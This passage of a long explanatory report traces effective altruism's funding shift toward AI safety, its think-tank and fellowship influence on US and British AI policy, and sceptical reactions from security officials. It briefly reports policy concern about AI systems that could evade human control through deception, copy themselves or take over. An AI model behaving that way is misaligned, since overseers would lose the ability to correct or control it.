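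| Share of money | All EA funders, 2019 | All EA funders, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | All except Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 44% | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks | 22% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The estimates for the two years are not strictly comparable. The 2019 estimate left out donors who didn't give explicitly in EA's name, whereas Moore counted more than 70 organisations, some of which raise money for climate work. Still, global health has kept its share of a much larger total, so the claim that EA has abandoned the poor for AI is false as far as funding is concerned.

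The table also shows how much the overall split depends on one funder. Half of Coefficient Giving's money went to catastrophic risks, but only about a tenth of everyone else's did. GiveWell accounts for much of that difference, since all the money it moves goes to global health. Excluding GiveWell, the other funders gave about 40% of their money to global health and 20% to catastrophic risks.

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is growing fast. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, about a third of everything Coefficient gave that year. Coefficient is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity funding grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part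 of 2026.

Even Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, did not foresee this. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Berger had spent most of his time at Coefficient on global health and wellbeing, and had doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now wrote that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

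Total funding has risen and GiveWell has held steady, which suggests that the money for AI did not come at the expense of the poor. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* concluded roughly the opposite in 2025 from public lists of grants, which seemed to show total funding falling and AI displacing global health. Jacco withdrew some of these conclusions after fuller figures came out. Public lists are a poor guide to recent years because funders publish many grants late or never. One reader thought that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

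Global health funding also surged in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder would give nearly six times the $175 million it had planned. To spend that much, it raised the most it will pay to save a year of healthy life from about $50 to about $100. In August it made its largest grant ever, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient and GiveWell together gave $276 million, and GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths. Coefficient's largest grant for AI safety is $160 million, to a new research organisation called Resolution.

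Beliefs about AI were a secondary reason for this surge. The main reason was that Coefficient expects much more money for global health in future, from its own backers and from others, and wants charities to be ready. But advanced AI, if all goes well, could also make the world so rich that poor countries need far less charity, and a donor who thinks this is likely has reason to help the poor sooner.

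Coefficient calls the money for GiveWell a one-off, but it plans to keep expanding its AI work for as long as it finds good projects. Other funders are expanding too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will direct $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025. The 2026 figure is a guess, made by doubling the amount for the first half of the year. AI could therefore take a much larger share of the movement's money in 2027, unless GiveWell finds other donors to replace Coefficient's billion.

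### Careers

Committed members turned to AI in their own work before donors did. According to 80,000 Hours, the most engaged members reported that 18% of their work in 2019 was on AI and 6% was on global poverty. Reducing poverty takes comparatively few effective altruists, because donors can pay established charities to hand out mosquito nets. AI safety had few established organisations to fund.

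80,000 Hours made the clearest shift toward AGI. It had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016 while continuing to advise on many others. Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March 2025, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that the group would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI.

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three main reasons for the change: AGI might arrive soon, people had a chance to influence it before governments settled the rules, and the organisation had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else. The organisation would do little or no further research on careers unrelated to AGI and less to build the EA community. It would keep its old articles online and still list other jobs, but more selectively. Biosecurity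 would still fall within the new focus where AI makes the danger worse.

The organisation described this as "taking a bet", and has since moved its forecast slightly later. The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030. Early in 2026 the staff changed this to "within the next decade", because they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. They don't give either period a probability above 50%. The change weakens the case for hurrying, though five extra years would make little difference to someone choosing a career now.

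Some members accepted the reasons but disliked how the decision was made. A newcomer wrote in *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that "the lack of transparency and input makes me feel wary". 80,000 Hours had introduced many people to effective altruism as a whole. It still says that not everyone who wants an impactful career should work on AI, but a reader interested in malaria or nuclear weapons now has to rely on older articles or go elsewhere.

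The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences, still supports the full range of causes. The Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that participation in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in the two previous years. The movement is therefore not shrinking as AI safety grows, though these figures don't show which causes drew people in.

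### The argument over direction

AI safety no longer depends on EA for recruits. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MacAskill has noticed AI safety groups displacing EA groups at universities, and some people he meets in the field regard EA as a legacy movement that can be left to fade.

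Arden Koehler, who directs 80,000 Hours' website, thinks this would be a mistake even for someone who cares only about AI. She thinks nobody yet has a reliable way to make AGI go well that could be scaled up with more money and staff, so the field needs people who keep asking whether their work helps and who drop it if it doesn't. AGI would also raise moral questions that common sense can't settle, such as whether AI systems deserve rights. People who work on AI can also be drawn by money, power and status, and a community with explicit moral aims can help them resist. Among the alternatives, Koehler thinks rationalists are less focused on doing good, people in the professional AI safety field rarely reconsider its aims, and a new movement would take too long to build.

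The case for moral flexibility is persuasive, but it is less clear that EA is still flexible. One of Koehler's critics feared that people who commit to one way of doing good will lose sight of the good itself, and gave the turn to AI by Koehler's employer as the clearest example. Koehler granted that there were "some concerning signs", though she had also met people in AI safety who questioned the prevailing views. Another reader doubted that EA's values would have much influence, however many safety researchers held them, because most of the people who build the models at AI companies don't share them.

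In 2025, MacAskill proposed that EA take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including problems that AI safety usually leaves out. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power, or AI persuasion might damage people's ability to tell what is true. People would also have to decide who may claim resources in space and how to treat AI systems that can suffer. He suggested that such topics make up at least 30% of what EA teaches newcomers, and that about 15% of its members work on them for now, rising to 30% or more. Work on established causes such as poverty, animals, pandemics and AI safety would continue.

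His main argument is neglectedness. A technical safety researcher can now start on about $1 million a year, including shares in the company, so the field will attract able people without EA's help, whereas hardly anyone is preparing for the other problems. He also thinks EA has become intellectually adrift, with its best thinkers busy elsewhere, and that hard new questions would revive it.

These areas are weakest on tractability, one of the movement's own criteria. MacAskill concedes that they have few organisations that could use more people, and he expects most members to do other work until that changes. He compares them to AI risk around 2014, which is encouraging if one thinks the movement's early work on AI did good.

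Others want the movement to finish the work it has already begun. *With the influx of new funding, don't hunt for new problems*, from 2026, argues that animals already suffer on a scale that dwarfs human suffering, and that searching for new causes will make it easier to keep ignoring them. But it still puts animals second to "making sure we don't all die". Members who favour work on global poverty have less say over Coefficient's budget or 80,000 Hours' plans than the leaders who favour work on AI. But they control their own donations, and most of the money from outside Coefficient already goes to the work they favour.

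## How did the concern reach governments and security institutions?

Effective altruists began paying for AI policy research in Washington in 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT appeared. Open Philanthropy funded think tanks and then fellows who worked inside government, while a few people with ties to the movement took senior posts in the White House. The results were clearest in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Several of its measures resembled proposals that a researcher at RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, had put to the Senate six weeks earlier.

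### Grants to think tanks

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and names Luke Muehlhauser as its investigator. Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute in 2012, when Karnofsky advised donors not to give to it.

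Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give most of their money. Its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* records a second grant to CSET, of $8 million, in January 2021. A third grant of $42 million, which CSET expected to last through 2025, brought the total to $105 million.

CSET studied many subjects besides AGI, including how the United States could find enough AI engineers. But almost all of its money in its first years came from one donor, Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

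RAND, by contrast, did not need Open Philanthropy to survive, because it has done research for the US government for 75 years and manages four federally funded research centres. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023, according to a *Politico* investigation that VentureBeat summarised that December. Open Philanthropy's gifts helped pay for RAND's new Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. The centre had only a handful of researchers at the time but had the money to hire more.

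The two think tanks, RAND and CSET, were well placed to explain AI to Congress. The heads of both were among the witnesses at a House science committee hearing in June 2023 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). That September, two of the three witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on threats from advanced technology came from the two organizations (U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

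Remco Zwetsloot helped recruit CSET's first staff in 2019. He met people who understood the technology very well but had never worked in policy, and it was safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought government was losing good people this way. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship that he would direct. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of the 2022 class at $2,869,940. The programme then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

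Zwetsloot described how the fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to government offices and think tanks that might want them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full-time for a year or two. Most earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Horizon kept the pay well below private-sector levels because it wanted people who would later accept a government salary. This seems to have worked. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

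In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) listed where they worked. The three senators Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on to help write AI legislation each had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on the House and Senate committees drafting AI rules.

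Outside organizations had long helped to staff the government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and nonprofits lend people to federal agencies, and Congress has its own rules for hosting fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to congressional offices since 1973. The National Science Foundation asked for money in a single budget to support 1,630 positions under the 1970 act, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Open Philanthropy had only a dozen or so fellows, though they worked in unusually useful places.

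The funder's stake in the subject was more unusual. Open Philanthropy had strong opinions about which AI risks mattered most. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funders have an interest. Even this had a precedent. *Politico* had reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was paying for associates to work in the White House science office.

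Disclosure was poor, mostly because of the law. Agencies don't have to report assignments under the 1970 act to the government's central personnel office, as Cruz complains in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Lazzaro writes that Open Philanthropy wielded its influence "covertly", which is too strong, since it published its grants and Horizon lists its fellows on its website. But someone reading a bill could not easily find out who had paid the staff who worked on it.

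Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Its fellows had worked on free COVID tests, Russian biotechnology and checking AI tools for unfairness. This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy was giving fellows orders, and there is no evidence that it was. But the programme could affect policy without orders, because Open Philanthropy had chosen AI and biotechnology as the subjects on which government needed specialists, and a senator with an AI specialist on the staff will probably do more about AI.

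### Jason Matheny and the White House

Jason Matheny's career connects most of these institutions. He worked at Oxford and the World Bank before joining the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for American spy agencies, and later became its director. In 2018 he was appointed to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. The next year he became CSET's founding director. He held senior technology posts at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) credits him with leading its policy on technology and national security. He has run RAND since July 2022.

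*Politico* described Matheny as a well-known effective altruist. He had directed IARPA before CSET existed, so he did not owe his position in government to the movement's money. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it was backing someone the intelligence agencies already trusted, which is probably a large part of why the grant worked.

Matheny also had ties to organisations with an interest in AI policy. Zwetsloot had worked under him at CSET, and he sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. In 2023 he was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but he was in effect helping to oversee the company while his think tank advised the government on how to regulate it. His term was due to end on 31 December 2023, so Cruz was probably out of date when he described Matheny as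 a trustee in September 2024.

While at the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who was running CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner obtained the paperwork and reported in April 2026 that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary under the 1970 act, while the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, therefore bore the cost. Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China.

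The Washington Examiner suggests a conflict of interest because Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later lobbied to keep those limits. Buchanan replied that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. That may have happened here, since many people with no interest in effective altruism also wanted to keep advanced chips from China's military.

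### RAND and Biden's executive order

Jeff Alstott had worked at IARPA and then with Jason Matheny in the White House before both went to RAND. On 19 September 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI models could already help someone carry out a biological attack that would cause a pandemic. His written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), proposed six measures. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October.

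In December *Politico* reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting Biden's executive order. According to a letter from Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the report said that a senior information scientist, evidently Alstott, and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They had worked mainly on Section 4, which covers safety and security. A few days before Biden signed it, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

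A RAND spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Sella Nevo, who directed the Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that *Politico*'s article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that RAND had advised policymakers for decades. "It is literally what we do," he said. He also said that neither he nor his centre had been involved in the order or known about it. His denial doesn't cover Alstott, who worked elsewhere at RAND and had written a report on AI security with Nevo and Matheny.

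Cruz exaggerated in writing that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, as the order's text shows (Federal Register, 2023).

| Alstott's proposal | Section 4 of Biden's order |
|---|---|
| Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Owners report clusters above a set capacity, and new rules make cloud companies report foreigners who train large models |
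| Developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft and leaks | Developers report what protection they have, using the same threshold |
| Independent assessors check these models, and unsafe ones wait until the problems are fixed | Developers report the results of their safety tests, but the government gets no power to delay a model |
| Companies and government get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing equivalent |
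| Companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, must know their customers | Officials write a framework that encourages sellers to screen customers |
| Sellers must screen DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | The framework encourages screening, and federally funded researchers must buy from companies that follow it |

Alstott wanted the government to require companies to act, but the White House mostly asked them to report what they were doing. His boldest idea was to make developers pass safety reviews, much as rocket companies do before a launch, but it was dropped.

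The threshold is the best evidence of RAND's influence. Alstott had suggested regulating models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, several times more than any earlier system, and the order used exactly that number. The order was more lenient about clusters, covering only those capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ per second, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify, ten times as many chips as Alstott had proposed. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster could train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days.

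*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cites several scholars who supported a threshold in 2023, starting with Gillian Hadfield and colleagues in July, so the general idea was not unique to RAND. The matching figures could also mean that Alstott was repeating something he had already discussed with officials.

Nevo was right that RAND did not introduce the provision on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Seven companies had already promised the White House in July to protect their weights, as Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported. They had also promised to let outside experts examine their products. Other parts of Section 4, such as labels for AI-generated images, do not appear in Alstott's testimony.

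RAND therefore probably shaped the reporting rules and perhaps the measures on synthetic DNA, which were a small part of an order with more than 100 instructions to federal agencies. It is hard to say how much Open Philanthropy's money contributed. Alstott and Matheny had left the White House only the year before, and their former colleagues would probably have listened to them without the grants, but the grants gave them more staff and time to work on AI.

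The order also shows how the worry about AGI changed as it became government policy. Its definition of the most capable models includes systems that could evade human control through deception, and its reporting provisions cover companies' tests of whether a model could copy itself. But most of Section 4 concerns more familiar dangers, such as biological weapons, hacking and foreign access to American computers. Officials could act on these without deciding whether AGI would escape human control.

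### Britain before the 2023 summit

Effective altruism began in Britain, but there is less evidence of its influence on the British government. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that he would host a global summit on AI. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives had just signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Many of them had no connection to effective altruism, so Sunak could have heard that AI might be dangerous from people outside the movement.

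Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, made front-page news that month by warning how little time was left to deal with AI. Spiked (2023), a magazine hostile to such fears, treated him as a leading alarmist. The coverage shows that someone close to the prime minister was worried about AI, but not that he was an effective altruist.

The links are clearer among the technical advisers. In September 2023 the government's Frontier AI Taskforce appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with long-standing ties to the movement, to its advisory board. The other members included Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They had much more standing than Christiano with the public and the security services. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute.

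The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, also worked with the British government, planning a November 2024 conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. FedScoop reported that Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the centre should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) also records his objection to an agreement the American and British governments had made that April to test AI models in similar ways. His letter requested information and did not establish that anyone had broken the law.

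### The network under Trump

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Most of Biden's senior AI officials moved to universities and think tanks, according to Pirate Wires, a technology publication, and a few joined AI companies. Matheny stayed at RAND, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $2.5 million in 2025.

Horizon was better prepared for a Republican government than its critics might have expected. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, it has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also taken fellows. Most of Horizon's money still came from the same couple, whose foundation, Good Ventures, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the cost of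 the original fellowship.

Some Horizon fellows have worked on limits on chip sales to China, a cause that many effective altruists share with people who simply want America to stay ahead. One worked on them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department office that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagree about both chip limits and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

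David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of doing much more than warning about risks. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work".

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI. It encourages companies to let the government see their most capable models 30 days before release, and it forbids agencies to require licences, according to Defense One (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The resemblance is not evidence that effective altruists influenced Trump's order, since his officials could see the new models' abilities for themselves.

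Moskovitz responded to the complaint about his investments in 2025 by transferring his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from the stake personally, but if its value rose, his charity would still have more to give away, including to the groups that advise governments on AI.

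## Why were policy and security professionals surprised?

The people these groups set out to advise were already working on AI. They were buying software for the armed forces, writing rules for drones and trying to stay ahead of China, and few of them thought AGI had much to do with that work. In 2023 many of them learned that effective altruism, which they either knew for funding malaria nets or had never heard of, was paying for specialists who thought AGI mattered most.

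### The agenda before ChatGPT

The White House had considered AGI once and put it aside. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), the National Science and Technology Council agreed with most private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. It also described the fear that superintelligent machines could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst" (passage reprinted in Robotics Law Journal, 2016). But it concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy" (quoted in MIRI, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, 2016). MIRI had sent in a submission, so officials had heard the argument from some of the people who took it most seriously.

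About a year later Miles Brundage, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, wrote a careers guide for 80,000 Hours called *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later. Much more dealt with present or near-term issues such as driverless cars, drones, job losses, biased algorithms and automated surveillance. He also noted that the field had too few experts in national security.

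Those experts had their own forum from 2018, when Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt. According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the commission was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence. The chapters of its *Draft Final Report* (2021) covered warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, the shortage of technical staff in government, confidence in AI systems, and privacy. When the final version came out that March, The Washington Times (2021) reported that its main message was to spend billions of dollars or fall behind China.

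Much of the Pentagon's work on AI was less dramatic than this. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, recall that the department had struggled for decades to turn promising prototypes into equipment that troops can use, a problem known as the "valley of death". It had the same trouble with cloud computing and swarming drones.

Almost everything on this agenda concerned AI that somebody already had or expected to buy fairly soon. Officials could price it, test it, or try to find out whether China had it. With AGI, they had nothing to buy and no enemy to watch. The commission also had little use for the argument that getting AI might be the danger, because its job was to work out how America could get AI faster.

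### Expecting a charity

In January 2024 VentureBeat asked Dan deBeaubien about effective altruism. He led AI research at the SANS Institute, a company that trains cybersecurity specialists, and chaired its working group on AI policy. He called the movement "definitely a force that's out there", but he seemed to think of it as an ethical AI organisation and not to know how much its members feared a catastrophe. He was concerned about the security risk of people using chatbots at work, and said of AI taking over, "I guess I don't really think much about that."

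The subject rarely came up in DeBeaubien's job, and he wasn't hostile to it. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology, had known the movement for longer and objected more. He told Brendan Bordelon of *Politico* that he first encountered it ten years earlier at Berkeley, where he thought it "a very cute, naive group of students" who hoped to save the world with malaria nets. Open Philanthropy then gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI $5.5 million in 2016 and another $11 million later. By the end of 2023, Dobbe no longer wanted to call his own work "AI safety", because he thought effective altruists had made it "a tainted word". Bordelon's article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, is the fullest record of how Washington reacted.

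Even a journalist who covered AI at first missed the connection between effective altruism and AI security. In December 2023 VentureBeat ran an article on why AI companies and RAND were so worried about the theft of model weights. Within days the reporter wrote another, admitting that the first had left out important context. All five people who wrote RAND's study on the subject had strong ties to effective altruism. Anthropic's head of information security, whom the reporter had also interviewed, helped run a book club for effective altruists in his field. A policy expert told the reporter that people in policy mistakenly tend not to expect ideological agendas in AI.

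Sella Nevo, one of the five authors, found the links unsurprising. He said effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had been in the field for long had probably dealt with them. This convincingly explains how the links arose, and 80,000 Hours had also been recommending information security as a career. But readers could reasonably want to know that the researchers and the company's security chief came from the same movement.

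Their advice did not depend on the movement's beliefs, since protecting valuable secrets is ordinary security work. Two of Anthropic's competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, also kept their weights secret, though for commercial reasons. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, didn't think language models posed an existential threat. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21, doubted that weights were the main thing a bad actor would need.

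### "Is there risk?"

Security analysts usually start from something they can observe, such as a break-in, an attack or an enemy building a weapon. Effective altruists often multiply how much the world could lose by a rough probability, as they did when comparing extinction with malaria. They can therefore give top priority to a danger that has never occurred.

Engineers who work on dangerous systems also have a tradition of deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces it to the Cold War, when the first risk analyses of nuclear systems established thresholds that engineers still use to judge defence systems. Governments have not agreed on such a threshold for AI. People from this tradition could accept that AI might be dangerous and still find it odd to debate remedies before anyone had agreed how to measure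 the danger.

One AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington complained anonymously to *Politico* that the debate had "skipped entirely over" research on the question "Is there risk?" Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, was equally impatient with effective altruists and their opponents, the effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. He told VentureBeat that neither philosophy was "particularly helpful", since both rested on a small group's assumptions about the world and there were "very real problems today".

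The most specific argument was over biological weapons. Researchers funded by Open Philanthropy had suggested that language models could make such weapons much easier to develop. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who studies harm to marginalised groups, was furious and said the information in their study was all "stuff that you can literally Google". Two anonymous biosecurity researchers told *Politico* they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would add much to the risk.

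Raji's objection is good because it suggests an experiment. Researchers could give one group a search engine and another group a search engine and a chatbot, then compare how far each gets with a plan for an attack. If the groups do equally well, the chatbot has added nothing. But the result would hold only for the model tested, and effective altruists were worried mainly about later ones. The anonymous researchers' point about future models is weaker, because nobody could have had this kind of evidence about those models in 2023.

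Alexander Berger replied on behalf of Open Philanthropy that data on potential catastrophes is "inherently limited because they haven't happened yet", but that this is no reason to dismiss those risks when the stakes are high. He said people had derided his organisation's work on pandemics as speculative until COVID arrived. He also acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI.

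COVID shows that a danger can be real while most people ignore it, but it is an imperfect precedent for AGI. Epidemiologists had records of many earlier pandemics, whereas nobody has ever lost control of an AGI. The history of nuclear weapons offers a closer comparison. In their foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner recall that in 1942 Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Compton had no past incidents to count either, but he could ask physicists to calculate how the atmosphere would behave. No theory allows a similar calculation for AGI. The lack of incidents therefore does not settle whether the danger is real, as Berger argued, though his critics were right that the probabilities were mostly guesswork.

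Biologists and security officials may also have different standards. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners in 2026, and 70% of those who answered the question said AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of biological weapons. The result surprised Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Hopkins usually found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. AI had improved enormously since 2023, so the survey can't show what security officials thought then. But it is a reason not to assume that the biosecurity researchers in *Politico* spoke for security professionals in general.

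### Ratcheting up the stakes

Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist and former effective altruist, thought the movement's people in Washington stood out for discussing "a whole different topic, in a whole different style". Regulators were used to practical disputes over copyright, racial profiling or lost jobs, but Hanson said the newcomers made abstract arguments about an abstract concern while "ratcheting up the stakes to the max". Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought that well-meaning concern for trillions of future people had led effective altruists down "some very strange philosophical rabbit holes".

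Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that once someone treats the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk "pales into insignificance". Policymakers spend much of their time trading one problem off against another, which is hard to do when one problem outweighs all the others. Yet Bremmer had put "ungoverned AI" fourth on his list of the year's geopolitical risks, and he thought it wrong to assume that the push to secure model weights was just cynical business.

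Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, showed that a legislator could use a warning about AI catastrophe when he knew exactly which decision to keep in human hands. In April 2023 he helped introduce a bill to stop the Pentagon from ever letting an AI launch a nuclear weapon by itself. That November, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute cornered him at a screening of the institute's film about AI causing a nuclear holocaust and urged him to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Lieu was noncommittal. He told *Politico* that most people who warned of existential threats seemed sincere, but he wondered why so few groups asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

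Samuel Hammond, an economist at Graves's think tank and an ally of the movement, objected to the suggestion that its members merely "believe this stuff". He asked whether that meant believing that pandemics can be bad, or that people were building digital minds that would become "scary powerful". He thought Washington could deal with present and future risks together. But when critics accused effective altruists of distracting lawmakers from present harms, he said they were "full of it" and made the same accusation in return, calling the question of racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction".

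*Politico* also wrote of the newcomers' "almost messianic" belief in an AI apocalypse. Its most extreme example was the rationalist Yudkowsky, who would risk a nuclear war to stop a dangerous AI. The article acknowledged that most effective altruists weren't so militant. People in AI safety also disagreed with one another more than their critics realised. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, reported more opposition than expected to the field's standard views, such as the idea that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

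One advocate reports taking a much milder approach. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind that year's statement on extinction risk. Orpheus expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most had no firm opinion and were grateful to meet someone who could explain what a large language model was. Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control as one of several dangers and rarely dwelt on it.

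Staff members often agreed that AI might cause extinction and were glad somebody was working on it, but they had no plans to do so themselves. About one in ten offices was considering a leading role in AI legislation, and Orpheus met only about four people who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help. Orpheus concluded that very few people who hear of an existential risk seriously consider working on it. Effective altruists habitually do, and people in Washington may have found this stranger than the risk itself.

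Orpheus acknowledged that congressional staff are supposed to be polite. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, who had tried similar work in 2018, thought that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. But many staffers asked Orpheus for a draft bill, which suggests they were not just being polite.

### "Infiltration" and "cult"

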